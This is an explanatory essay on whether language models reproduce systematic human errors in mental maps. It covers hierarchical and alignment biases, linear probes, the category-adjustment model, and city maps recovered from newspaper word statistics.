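# Do Language Models Inherit the Distortions of Human Spatial Memory?

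## What would it mean for a language model to inherit a distorted mental map?

People misremember where places are in systematic ways, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made some of the same mistakes. A standard example is the direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto. Toronto is east and slightly south of Portland, at about 43.7 degrees north compared with Portland's 45.5, but it seems as if it should be further north because Canada lies north of the United States.

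Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, found that people's judgments of the direction between two places are biased toward the direction between the states or countries that contain them. Psychologists call this hierarchical bias. According to Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, most people in the 1978 experiments put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon. (Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, describes the same mistake from those experiments, but with Portland, Maine, instead of Toronto.) Fulman and his co-authors asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2 ten times each for the intercardinal direction (northeast, southeast, southwest or northwest) from Portland to Toronto. None of the thirty answers matched their answer key, which had southeast, and the most common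 wrong answer was northeast.

The models may have picked up the mistake by learning from what people write. But the same thirty answers could have come about in other ways, some of which have nothing to do with human error. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what a mental map is and what a language model has in place of one.

### Cognitive maps

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 to explain how rats found food in a maze from starting points they had not tried before. The term now refers to a person's stored knowledge of where places are relative to one another. *The Map in Our Head Is Not Oriented North*, a study of how people remember a real environment, describes Tolman's proposal as "both intuitive and controversial". Much of the controversy comes from the word "map", which suggests a picture that the mind can look up. Tversky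 instead uses "cognitive map" to mean whatever mental apparatus lies behind a person's judgments of distance and direction. She doubts that this apparatus forms a coherent whole, because people's errors do not seem consistent with any single map.

She also treats the errors as clues. They follow a pattern, whereas simple fading of memory would scatter them at random, so something in the way people organise the information must produce them. Stevens and Coupe proposed a model of how this could work, in which memory explicitly stores the direction between two places only when both lie in the same larger unit. A person who has to relate Portland to Toronto therefore has no stored direction to use. Instead, the person recalls that Canada is north of the United States and infers that Toronto is north of Portland.

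Everything in that person's memory could be true. Toronto is in Canada, and Canada as a whole lies to the north, so the mistake is in the inference. Tversky warns that in practice it is hard to tell whether a distorted judgment comes from a distorted representation or from biased processing of an accurate one, and she uses the term for both. The same difficulty applies to language models, though researchers can at least examine their internals.

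### How a language model learns about places

A language model learns from a corpus, the body of text that its developers collect. Training software gives the model a stretch of this text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. The software repeats this across the corpus, which for Llama-2 contained two trillion tokens. The procedure doesn't require a map, but a model will predict the end of "we drove north from Portland and reached" better if its numbers somehow reflect where Seattle is.

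Static word embeddings, an older and much simpler technique, show how geography can get into such numbers. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, typically 300, computed from the words that occur near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models* that places in one region tend to share the vocabulary of a language, a culture and a climate, so their lists are similar even if no sentence in the corpus mentions a position. The technique is crude, since "Portland" has the same list whether the writer meant the city in Oregon or the one in Maine.

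A modern language model also starts from a fixed list of numbers (a vector) for each token, but then revises it in context. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes the steps. The model divides the text into tokens, gives each its initial vector, and updates the vectors through a series of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a later token draw on information from earlier ones. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. After the model processes "Portland, Oregon", the activations at the last token can reflect the right Portland. Combining information across tokens matters because a name often spans several of them. Barenholtz found that 97 percent of a large set of names of places and historical figures took up more than one token in Pythia, an open research model.

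### Reading a latitude out of the numbers

An embedding or an activation is hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which carries the label "latitude". To find out whether latitude is in there, researchers use a linear probe, a simple regression of the form

predicted latitude = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the numbers that the model computed for a place name and the w's are weights. The researcher takes many places of known latitude, fits the weights and b on some of them, and tests the formula on the rest. If it works on places that played no part in the fitting, the numbers contain information about latitude that a weighted sum can extract.

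The usual score is R², the share of the variation in latitude that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. In an invented example, two probes are tested on four cities, two in a southern country and two in a northern one. The first probe makes a small error on every city. The second uses only the country each city is in, and gives every city its country's average.

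| City | Country | True latitude | First probe | Country-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | South | 31 | 33 | 38 |
| Birch | South | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Cedar | North | 43 | 45 | 50 |
| Elm | North | 57 | 55 | 50 |

The average latitude is 44, and the squared distances from it add up to 169 + 1 + 1 + 169 = 340. The first probe's squared errors add up to 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 13, so its R² is 1 − 13/340, or about 0.96. The country-only probe misses every city by 7 degrees, so its squared errors add up to 196 and its R² is about 0.42.

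Birch is in the southern country but lies farther north than Cedar, just as Portland lies farther north than Toronto. The country-only probe puts Cedar 12 degrees north of Birch, which is pure hierarchical bias, yet its R² looks respectable. The first probe has an almost perfect R² but also puts Cedar north of Birch, by one degree. A high R² therefore doesn't show that a model has a given close pair in the right order, and a middling R² may reflect little more than knowledge of countries. Barenholtz checks whether his probes reflect more than this by comparing them with a predictor that receives only the true country of each place.

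### What a model answers and what it holds

The thirty answers about Toronto are behavioural evidence, taken from the model's recorded replies, while a probe's score is internal evidence about what a researcher can read from the activations. Neither can replace the other. A wrong answer, for example, is poor evidence that the underlying knowledge is wrong. Fulman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could print the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still give the wrong direction between them. The positions were available to the model in some form, but it either did not use them or used them badly.

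Conversely, a probe may extract information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers, because the probe is a separate tool that researchers fit to the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change too.

Qin and colleagues did this with family trees. One prompt stated that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. Another had Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same roles. The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from the second prompt. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, with no sign of Eve's link to her own mother, Daisy. This is much stronger evidence than a probe result, because the intervention changed the model's behaviour in a predictable way.

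They also found that the open models they tested mostly stored relationships as separate pairwise links and combined them when a question required it, rather than working out a global coordinate system in advance. The prompt had just introduced these relationships, and geography learned in training may well be organised differently. But if a model handles places in the same way, with one link from Toronto to Canada and another from Canada to the United States, it could make the error that Stevens and Coupe described in people without having a distorted map.

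### Four explanations of a humanlike error

Before running any tests, Fulman and colleagues gave three reasons to expect human-style bias in models. People's misconceptions may appear in the text. Writers also simplify, and a model may adopt the simplified version. And a model may follow conceptual associations even where they conflict with the geography. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) illustrate the last two in a companion workshop paper, *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models*: writers often describe the United States as south of Canada although parts of it lie farther north, and a model might take a "west coast" city to be the westernmost one without allowing for the curve of the coast. They add that their approach may not be able to identify which of these sources is at work. Dividing the sources slightly differently, into four, makes them easier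 to test, because each then leads to a prediction that the others do not.

An inherited error is a mistake or simplification that a model repeats because people made it in the training text. For example, if many people write about going "up" to Toronto from Portland, the model could learn to do the same. Errors inherited this way should vary with the language and content of the corpus. A model trained mostly on Portuguese text should make the mistakes of people who write in Portuguese, and removing the sentences that contain a mistake should weaken the error. To show inheritance, the model's errors must also match the writers' errors, since a difference between languages could have another cause. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias in models that choose among fixed answers, cites earlier evidence that models recall geographic facts unevenly across countries, so one corpus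 may simply contain less about Canada than another.

Suppose instead that nobody ever wrote anything false about Toronto. The corpus would still mention the city alongside Ottawa, Ontario and Canadian winters, so a model may group it with the rest of Canada and place it too far north. People also learn geography country by country. Both would then make the same error because they learned places in regional groups, without either copying it from the other. This is a shared-structure error, and it should appear even when every statement in the training text is true. A researcher can check this by writing the training text, about an invented country if necessary. Tversky reports that Stevens and Coupe found the same distortion in new human subjects who had learned artificial maps, about which there was no folklore to pick up.

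The distinction between inherited error and shared structure is not always clear. "Canada is north of the United States" is a simplification, but it is also a fair statement about the two countries as wholes. It seems most useful to call an error inherited only if the text is wrong about the places in question, and to count it as shared structure if the model itself draws a false conclusion from true sentences.

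A learning artifact has no human source. It comes from training, from the way a model handles numbers, or from the form of the question, and it resembles a human error by coincidence. The Portland question could easily produce one. According to the answer key, the direction is only 4 degrees off due east, but the question does not allow "east" as an answer, and the prompt ended with "Just the direction, nothing else", which discourages reasoning through the answer. A model that placed the two cities at the same latitude would have to pick northeast or southeast for some other reason, perhaps because one of the words is more common. Errors of this kind should change if the question uses decimal degrees instead of degrees and minutes, or asks "which city is farther north?" instead of asking for a compass direction. If an error disappears when the model has to write out the coordinates first,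 the stored positions were probably sound, but the shortcut the model took before may still have come from people.

Last, an apparent error may be a scoring artifact, meaning that it disappears when the answer key is corrected. A path from Portland to Toronto that keeps one compass heading, which is a straight line on a Mercator map, runs at about 93 degrees, just south of east. The shortest path over the globe starts at about 78 degrees, which is north of east, and later curves southward. If the key used this initial great-circle bearing, "northeast" would be the right answer and most of the models' failures would become successes. Asking which city is farther north avoids the ambiguity, because Toronto is at a lower latitude than Portland. For some other pairs, the two methods agree. Reno is northwest of San Diego by both, although most people in the 1978 experiments thought it was northeast.

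All four explanations can be true at once, for different questions or even for the same one. For example, a model may learn a regional grouping from true sentences, false sentences may reinforce it, and the question may not allow "east" as an answer.

### Whether the model learned from text

A model can also inherit distortions from writing only if it learned its geography from writing. A static word embedding certainly did, since it is trained only on text, but current commercial models may have learned it partly from other sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video among the training data. Images can include maps, and code can include files of coordinates. Even a text-only corpus is likely to contain tables that give Toronto's latitude to two decimal places, which are a very different source from a traveller's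 remark about going up to Canada. If a model with access to all this still puts Toronto north of Portland, the error is unlikely to come from a lack of accurate information. If it gets the answer right, it may have learned that from a map, in which case its success would be little evidence of what prose alone can teach.

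## How do people's mental maps go wrong?

People get geography wrong for many ordinary reasons, such as never having learned where Reno is. To tell a distortion from ignorance, psychologists pick places for which a suspected habit of thought would lead people to one particular wrong answer, then check whether people give that answer more often than the right one.

### Cities that take their direction from their state

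Stevens and Coupe had people draw the direction from one American city to another as a line on a circle with north marked at the top. Tversky remarks that the lines were not bad on the whole. The interesting errors came from pairs of cities whose east-west order is the opposite of their states'. Reno, for example, is west of San Diego, although Nevada is mostly east of California. *Evidence of hierarchies in cognitive maps* (Hirtle and Jonides, 1985) gives another example, in which people typically judge Seattle to be southwest of Montreal when it is northwest, by about two degrees of latitude.

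The experimenters chose such pairs to elicit mistakes, so the error rates are a poor measure of how often people are wrong about geography in general. But they show what people fall back on, with both real and invented maps.

Response times are a different kind of evidence, because they come from questions that people mostly get right. Tversky describes an experiment by Wilton, who asked British subjects whether statements such as "London is north of Liverpool" were true. They answered faster when the two places were in different countries, even if those places were closer together than a pair within one country. Maki ran a similar experiment with cities in North Dakota and Minnesota. Within a state, people took longer the closer together the cities were, as expected if they had to compare two positions. When the cities were in different states, they answered quickly whatever the distance,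 as though they only needed to know which state each city was in.

An earlier experiment by Stevens, summarised by Hirtle and Jonides, fits this too. After judging whether Ohio or California is farther west, people were quicker to compare Cleveland with San Francisco, but no quicker to compare Indianapolis with Reno. If they had been scanning a mental picture of the country, both comparisons should have become easier, since Indiana borders Ohio and Nevada borders California.

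Some of the best-known examples are weaker evidence for this kind of reasoning than others, however. People wrongly put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon. Stevens and Coupe's explanation is that people reason from the states, but Tversky's (1981) *Distortions in Memory for Maps* suggests that people remember the border with Canada as straighter than it is. Maine touches that border and Oregon does not, so if the border were straight, the eastern Portland would be farther north. Both explanations involve the states, but in Tversky's the error comes from misremembering the shape of the country.

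### Continents in line and coastlines upright

Tversky's own experiments started from perception. A continent on a map is a figure on a mostly empty background, which makes its exact position hard to remember. Its position is easier to remember relative to another figure, but people who remember it this way tend to line the two up, which is called alignment bias. The United States and Europe look like neighbours across the Atlantic, so people should remember them as level, although Europe is farther north. They should also remember South America as directly below North America, although it is farther east.

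Tversky gave Stanford students the circle task, using pairs of cities for which treating the continents as lined up would lead to the wrong answer. At least 51 students answered each question.

| Pair | True relation | Wrong, as predicted (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia and Rome | Rome is farther north | 78 | 10 |
| Los Angeles and Algiers | Algiers is farther north | 59 | 26 |
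| Chicago and Monaco | Monaco is farther north | 64 | 22 |
| Washington and Madrid | Madrid is farther north | 47 | 25 |
| Seattle and Paris | Paris is farther north | 54 | 20 |
| New York and Santiago | Santiago is farther east | 80 | 18 |
| Miami and Lima | Lima is farther east | 86 | 8 |
| Boston and Rio de Janeiro | Rio is farther east | 59 | 36 |

The remaining students drew a line exactly along a compass axis, and Tversky left them out of the comparison because people who are guessing may well draw such lines. In most of the pairs, the two cities are nearly level in latitude or longitude, but Rio is almost 28 degrees of longitude east of Boston, and a majority still put it to the west. The curvature of the earth might justify the answers for Portland and Toronto, but not for Philadelphia and Rome. Rome is at a higher latitude than Philadelphia, and the shortest path there also starts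 well north of east, at a bearing of about 56 degrees.

Other students chose between a correct map and one that Tversky had altered to align the continents. Seventy-five of 115 students chose the altered map of the Americas, and 135 of 215 chose the altered world map. These are clear majorities, but more than a third of the students chose the correct map.

Alignment bias is easy to confuse with hierarchical bias because both tie a city's remembered position to that of the land around it. But Europe is north of the United States, so a person who knew that and inferred Rome's position from Italy's would correctly place Rome north of Philadelphia. To make the alignment mistake, a person must misplace the continents themselves. A language model that knew only the true average position of each country would therefore make the Toronto mistake but not the Rome one, so pairs like Philadelphia and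 Rome are useful for telling the two biases apart.

Rotation bias is the tendency to remember a tilted thing as upright. San Francisco Bay and the coast down to Monterey run from northwest to southeast, but residents tend to think both run north to south. Between 62 and 72 percent of Tversky's students got the east-west order wrong for each of four pairs of local cities. For example, most put Berkeley east of Palo Alto, when it is slightly west. She also gave 60 students a cut-out of South America to place in a frame, and 75 percent set it more upright than it is.

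People could also get the Bay Area pairs wrong without a mental picture, just by reasoning from facts they know. Berkeley is in what locals call the East Bay, and Monterey is on the Pacific coast, which people know is the western edge of the country. Tversky herself notes that people talk of driving "down the coast to Monterey", so ordinary speech contains the same simplification.

This explanation does not work for invented places. Twenty-four students studied four invented maps for one minute each, then answered direction questions and drew the maps from memory. Tversky scored each critical pair of cities −1 for an error in the predicted direction, 0 for a line along an axis and +1 for a correct or overcorrected answer, so totals could range from −4 to +4. The average was −1.46 on the direction questions and −1.08 on the drawings. She suggests that the drawings were more accurate because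 drawing a whole map requires making all the positions fit together, whereas a direction question involves only two cities.

In her last experiment, Tversky replaced the geography with meaningless shapes. Students looked at the shapes in frames for 15 seconds each and then stuck cut-outs of them into empty frames. On the same scale, two groups averaged −1.96 and −2.05. A third group was told that people tend to line shapes up with the frame or with each other, and to avoid doing so, but the warning made no difference and they averaged −1.97. People who could look back at the originals while they worked still averaged −0.62, although Tversky thinks this error may also come from memory, since most of them glanced at the page and then away. The shapes had no names or reputations and nobody had ever written about them, so at least some alignment and rotation must come from the way people see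 and remember shapes.

The same tendencies appear in places that people know from walking around. Forty-five Stanford students drew usable maps of the area around their university, and all of them drew the university's main entrance street at a right angle to the main road, although the two meet at 60 degrees.

### Distances that stretch at a border

The way people group places affects their judgments of distance as well as direction. Hirtle and Jonides tested whether this happens without official borders, using landmarks in central Ann Arbor, Michigan. To find out how each person grouped the town, they had six women at the university memorise 32 landmarks and recall the whole list 14 times, usually starting from a landmark the experimenters named. If a woman always recalled the train station, the farmers' market and the Broadway bridge together, the researchers took these to be a group in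 her mind. They then compared pairs of landmarks that were about equally far apart, one pair within a group and the other across two groups.

The women judged pairs across groups to be farther apart. This border bias was small but reliable in their distance estimates, the maps they built from wooden blocks and the maps they drew. Their knowledge was mostly sound, and their numerical estimates correlated at 0.80 with the true distances. Knowing whether a pair was in the same group raised R² by only 0.01, to 0.67, in the estimates, and by 0.03 in each kind of map.

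Six people is a small sample, though the researchers analysed each woman separately, which avoids averaging several different mental maps into one that nobody has. A more awkward problem, which they raise themselves, is that the repeated recall may have created the groups that the women then used to estimate distances. Allen and Kirasic (1985) largely avoid this problem in *Effects of the cognitive organization of route knowledge on judgments*. Subjects in their first experiment divided a real route into segments, subjects in the second judged distances along it, and the segments biased the judgments. In *Subjective hierarchies in spatial memory*, McNamara, Hardy and Hirtle (1989) looked for personal groupings in layouts with no boundaries. Lopez and Bosco (2022) report in *Distortions in Spatial Mental Representation Affect Sketch Maps in Young Adults* that the 1989 study found people imposed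 groupings even there, and that these affected the distances they remembered.

Results for physical barriers are more mixed, and seem to depend a good deal on how researchers ask about distance. Hirtle and Jonides mention a study by Newcombe and Liben in which barriers increased the distances that researchers calculated from people's rankings, but not the distances that people estimated visually. In another study, at a summer camp, Cohen, Baldwin and Sherman found the effect in numerical estimates but only partly when people reconstructed the layout.

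Lopez and Bosco wondered whether some of the distortions come from having to put spatial knowledge into words. They had 260 Italian students mark Paris, London and Amsterdam with crosses in an empty box. Paris and Amsterdam are the farthest apart of the three, but the sea separates London from both. The students overestimated the distances across the sea relative to the one on land, with a medium-sized effect, so the bias evidently does not come only from giving verbal answers. The researchers oddly measured distance by adding the horizontal and vertical gaps between the crosses, but on an accurate map Paris to Amsterdam is still the longest of the three distances by that measure.

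People can overestimate distances across a border that no longer exists. *How border walls trick the human brain and psyche* (Wapner, 2020) describes a 2005 study by Carbon and Leder of how Germans judged distances between cities fifteen years after reunification. The 83 participants, some raised in the East and some in the West, overestimated distances across the former Iron Curtain, especially if they disliked reunification. The science magazine Nautilus gives the example of Düsseldorf and Leipzig, which are 391 kilometres apart. Opponents of reunification guessed 526 kilometres, about 35 percent too high, while supporters guessed 429, about 10 percent too high.

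Wapner reports that Carbon later went back to the data and found that the participants had been picturing the drive on the Autobahn. The road from Düsseldorf to Leipzig is longer than the straight line, which may account for part of the overestimate. It would not explain why opponents gave higher figures than supporters, unless the opponents also imagined a longer drive.

Attitudes have affected distance estimates elsewhere, though the pattern is less clear. Carbon and Hesslinger (2013), in *Attitudes and cognitive distances*, found that Germans who liked Barack Obama's programme judged American cities to be closer to European ones than Germans who disliked it did. They also summarise an earlier study by Carbon, in which people who disliked the Iraq war but liked Americans overestimated transatlantic distances. In Wapner's account of what seems to be the same study, the people who overestimated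 either disliked both or liked both. With two attitudes to combine, one can find a plausible explanation for almost any result, so these findings seem to merit less weight than the basic border effect. Wapner also mentions a Chinese finding that people judge cities with a shared dialect to be closer together, which is more relevant to learning from text because the grouping is linguistic.

### Lopsided distances

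People may judge the distance from A to B to be different from the distance from B to A. Sadalla, Burroughs and Staplin (1980) used students' ratings to identify landmarks on the Arizona State campus, then asked for distances between a landmark and a lesser-known building. Tversky reports that students judged the lesser-known building to be closer to the landmark than the landmark was to the lesser-known building. A map can't reproduce this, because it would need two distances between the same two points.

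Some of the asymmetry in people's distance estimates is just random error. Hirtle and Jonides cite a study by Cadwallader in which only 259 of 1,500 estimates were the same in both directions, but they point out that he gave no baseline for random error. A person who guesses the same distance twice will rarely give the same number, so the useful evidence is a consistent bias towards landmarks.

Carbon and Hesslinger asked people to estimate the distance between every pair of 13 cities in both directions, such as Berlin to New York and New York to Berlin, and found that on average the order made no difference. This is hardly a failed replication of the campus study, because all the cities were well known, so there was no contrast between landmarks and obscure places. The same people also answered in both directions within about 20 minutes, and Tversky had predicted that people would make their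 answers consistent if they noticed they were being asked the same thing twice.

Holyoak and Mah (1982) found another effect of reference points when they asked people in Ann Arbor to judge the distances between seven American cities from San Francisco to New York. Some subjects imagined that they were on the east coast and others that they were on the west coast. As Tversky describes it, each group exaggerated the distances between cities near its imagined position relative to those between cities far away. The subjects are very unlikely to have stored a separate distorted map for each coast, so some of the distortion must arise when people work out an answer.

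Where people actually live can also affect their estimates of location. Friedman, Mohr and Brugger (2012), in *Representational pseudoneglect and reference points both influence geographic location estimates*, report that western Canadians place North American cities too far west. They attribute the bias to both reference points and pseudoneglect, a slight tendency of healthy people to favour the left side of space, which is west on most maps.

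### Guessing latitudes by region

A direction question gives one bit of information about two places. Friedman and Brown (2000), in *Reasoning About Geography*, got much more by asking people for the latitude or longitude of cities across the Old and New Worlds. Together, the estimates show where a person places each region and which cities they group together. People divided continents into their own regions and placed the cities accordingly. According to Lopez and Bosco, the estimates came from a typical location for the region or other general knowledge about it, not from what people knew about the individual city.

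People mentally group places into regions that do not always match countries. In *The development of geographic categories and biases*, Kerkman, Friedman and colleagues (2003) asked 58 children and university students to locate major North American cities. Nine-year-olds had a distinct home region but did not separate Canadian cities from those of the northern United States. By eleven, children had the same regions as the students, and these did not simply follow national borders. If a test uses only "Canada" and "the United States" as categories, its predictions of where the bias should appear may therefore be wrong.

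Friedman and Brown also gave people the true locations of a few cities, called seeds, and asked for the estimates again. Some seeds changed estimates in regions other than their own, and the pattern showed which regions depend on one another in people's minds. People seem to reason that if a city is farther north than they thought, similar cities are too, and perhaps the neighboring region as well. The results are hard to explain if people rely on a fixed mental picture in which each city has its own spot.

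### Three accounts of where the error comes from

Stevens and Coupe attribute the errors to how people store locations. In their model, people store no direction between places on opposite sides of a border, so they have to infer one. The fast answers about places in different states support this. But the model does not explain why people misplace whole regions, as when they line up Europe with the United States.

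Tversky's explanation is perceptual. People group and straighten figures, and any cities inside the figures move with them. Her results with meaningless shapes are the best evidence for this. Klippel, Knuf and colleagues add further support in *Perceptually induced distortions in cognitive maps*. People judge cities to be closer together if a route on the map connects them. Klippel and colleagues argue that this is because the drawn line joins the two cities into one visual object, rather than because people know what roads are for. They found the effect whether or not they presented the display as a map. A perceptual explanation does not apply to a system that has never seen a map, though such a system might give the same answers for another reason.

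People may instead work out the answer when asked, using what they know about regions. The imagined coasts and the effects of seeds both suggest this. The main difference from the storage model is that people could use more kinds of evidence, such as a city's climate, its language or a fact learned five minutes ago, as well as the state it is in.

In practice these accounts overlap, and Tversky allows that several of her shortcuts may apply at once. The results with meaningless shapes show that perception alone is sometimes enough to produce these errors, and those with imagined coasts show that the errors sometimes arise without a distorted memory. But we can't tell from either result why a particular person put Reno east of San Diego.

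### Why a sensible guess can be wrong in a regular way

Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan proposed the category-adjustment model in 1991. It applies to remembered locations of all kinds, down to dots on a page. Plumert and Hund (2001) explain the idea: people start from an inexact memory of the location itself and then adjust it towards the centre of the region it belongs to. For latitude, this gives

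estimate = λ × memory + (1 − λ) × category average

where λ (lambda) is the weight on the specific memory. The best value for it is

λ = σ²(category) / (σ²(category) + σ²(memory))

Here σ(category) is the spread of the true latitudes within the category, and σ(memory) is the typical size of the random error in memory. If memory is very noisy, λ is small and the person relies mostly on the category. If the places in a category are widely spread, its average is a poor estimate for any one of them, and the person should rely mostly on memory.

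Suppose, with invented numbers, that latitudes within a country have a spread of 3 degrees and memory has a noise of 4 degrees. Then λ = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. Suppose also that the average latitude is 50 degrees for Canada and 38 for the United States, and that the person happens to remember both cities correctly.

| City | Memory | Category average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 43.7 | 50 | 0.36 × 43.7 + 0.64 × 50 = 47.7 |
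| Portland | 45.5 | 38 | 0.36 × 45.5 + 0.64 × 38 = 40.7 |

Blending reversed the order that the person had remembered correctly, placing Toronto 7 degrees north of Portland when it should be almost 2 degrees south.

This seems a foolish thing to do until one looks at all the other cities. Someone who relies on memory alone has a typical error of 4 degrees, and someone who always gives the country's average has one of 3. For the blend, the average squared error is

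λ² × σ²(memory) + (1 − λ)² × σ²(category) = 0.13 × 16 + 0.41 × 9 ≈ 5.8

so the typical error is about 2.4 degrees, which is better than either. The formula for λ is just the value that makes this sum as small as possible.

With these numbers, blending increases the expected error for unusual cities, those more than about 5.8 degrees of latitude from their country's average. If latitudes follow a bell curve, only about one city in twenty is that far away. Toronto and Portland both are, at 6.3 and 7.5 degrees. They are also the sort of cities that an experimenter looking for errors would choose.

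Blending also makes people's errors more alike. Suppose that many people remember the two cities with independent noise of 4 degrees. If they relied on memory alone, about 38 percent would wrongly put Toronto north of Portland. If they all blended, more than 99 percent would. Blending shrinks random errors, because each person's memory counts for only 0.36 of the answer, but it also shifts everyone's answer in the same direction. People can therefore be more accurate on average and still make the same mistake.

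The model also predicts that people should make fewer of these errors about places they know well. If someone knows both cities well, with a noise of only 1 degree, λ rises to 0.9. The estimates become 44.3 for Toronto and 44.8 for Portland, which is the right order. Lopez and Bosco summarise Friedman and Brown's results as showing that estimates don't depend on knowledge of the individual city. If so, people are putting almost no weight on specific memories, perhaps because they have none for most cities.

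The arithmetic isn't specific to humans, so a language model that blended in this way would also make the Toronto mistake, as a shared-structure error.

The model does not account for every distortion. When two places belong to the same region, blending moves both towards the same average by the same proportion, which brings them closer together but keeps their order. So it can't explain why people wrongly put Berkeley east of Palo Alto, unless they assign the two to different regions. It also can't explain why people put Rome south of Philadelphia if it uses the true averages for the United States and Italy, because Rome would still come out further north.

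The formula can even predict the opposite of rotation. When people reproduce the position of a dot in an empty circle, they seem to divide the circle into quarters and shift the dot towards the middle of its quarter. A dot just beside the vertical axis therefore ends up farther from the axis, whereas Tversky's students moved tilted shapes closer to it. Both results can be right if the vertical is a border between categories for a dot and the standard position for a shape. But the formula doesn't specify which role the vertical plays, so someone has to decide that in advance.

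## How much of people's geography, errors included, can be recovered from word statistics?

A language model can only pick up people's geography from text if the text contains it. Researchers can check whether it does with much simpler methods that only count which words occur near each other. Psychologists did most of this work to learn about people. If word counts alone yield a rough map, readers may get part of their mental maps from reading. For language models, the errors are the interesting part, because if the map from word counts is wrong in the same places as people are, a model trained on similar text could have learned its mistakes from that training.

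### A map made from newspapers

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) started from the idea that writers mention nearby cities in similar contexts. They took samples of three to five million words from the mid-1990s Wall Street Journal, New York Times and Los Angeles Times, and tried to recover a map of 50 large American cities from each.

They first built a table with a row for every word and a column for every paragraph (53,263 rows and 35,299 columns for the New York Times). Each cell held the number of times the word occurred in the paragraph, weighted so that words found everywhere counted for less. Most cells were zero, and Memphis and Nashville might never share a paragraph even if they often appear near the same words. The researchers therefore used latent semantic analysis, which compresses each row to 300 numbers so that words that appear in similar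 contexts get similar numbers. The result is an early kind of static word embedding. Researchers now use static embeddings as a baseline when they probe larger models.

Next, they compared each pair of cities by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. This gave a 50-by-50 table of similarities, laid out like the mileage chart in a road atlas. Finally, they used multidimensional scaling, which arranges the cities as points on a flat page so that the distances between them reflect the similarities as closely as possible.

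The map built from word statistics has no fixed orientation, since rotating it leaves all the distances the same. To compare it with the real map, Louwerse and Zwaan used bidimensional regression, which shifts, rotates and resizes one map to fit another and measures how well they match with a correlation, r. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in position that the fit accounts for.

| Newspaper | r | r² |
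|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.529 | 0.28 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| New York Times | 0.277 | 0.08 |

Maps recovered from word statistics are poor but better than chance. In *The Chinese Route Argument*, Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) got correlations of 0.57 for 48 cities in China, using Chinese books, and 0.53 for 50 cities in the Middle East, using Arabic texts. When they randomly paired estimates with cities in simulations, the average correlation was 0.13. Louwerse and Benesh also recovered some of the layout of Middle-earth from Tolkien's novels.

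News stories often open with the name of a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville could look similar just because "Tenn." follows both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted only how often two city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The fit was still 0.32, so shared state names can't be the whole explanation. However, some of those close pairs may come from lists of shops or flights, which are poor evidence of how people picture the country.

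Some of the errors in these maps clearly have no human source, which makes them learning artifacts by the definitions used here. In one newspaper analysis, "New York" and "New Orleans" had a cosine similarity of 0.88, apparently because both names contain "new", which also made "New York" similar to "new car". None of the 50 words closest to "Seattle" was among the closest to "Portland".

### Mistakes that newspapers and students share

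In their second study, Louwerse and Zwaan gave 28 students at the University of Memphis a sheet with an empty square that stood for the United States, and asked them to mark the same 50 cities. The students' average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, much better than the newspapers in most cases. (Their score on the bidimensional regression was only 0.56, which is hard to square with those figures. The finding that newspapers did about as well as students on that measure therefore deserves some caution.)

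The newspaper maps accounted for 16 to 35 percent of the variation in the students' latitudes, and about the same for longitudes. Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that people's estimates may come partly from language. But a correct map would have predicted the students' answers even better, and the newspaper maps could match those answers because both are partly accurate, even if the two are unrelated.

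The published correlations allow a rough check for shared mistakes. If the newspapers' errors were unrelated to the students', the correlation between their estimates should be close to the product of each one's correlation with the truth. For longitude in the Wall Street Journal, that product is 0.607 × 0.806, or 0.49.

| Newspaper | Coordinate | Expected if errors are unrelated | Actual correlation with students |
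|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Longitude | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Wall Street Journal | Latitude | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| New York Times | Longitude | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| New York Times | Latitude | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Los Angeles Times | Longitude | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Los Angeles Times | Latitude | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The agreement is higher than expected in all six cases. The correlation that remains after allowing for the true positions ranges from about 0.19 to 0.50. With 50 cities, it needs to be about 0.28 to stand out from chance, and only the two New York Times figures are above that. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the newspaper maps and the students were wrong in the same ways.

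The newspapers stand in for everything that Americans read and hear, as the students are unlikely to have gotten their errors from the New York Times of 1994 itself. The errors could also be shared-structure errors, if writers and students both group the cities of the Midwest together.

Louwerse and Zwaan looked for one human error in the newspaper maps. They cite a finding that Texans misjudge the positions of Mexican cities more than Albertans do, despite living much closer. Similarly, the map based on the Los Angeles Times had larger errors for western cities than the maps based on the two New York papers, and smaller errors for the Midwest. The Memphis students misplaced southern cities, which seems to fit the pattern. However, they also misplaced western cities, which are far from Memphis, so the parallel is weak.

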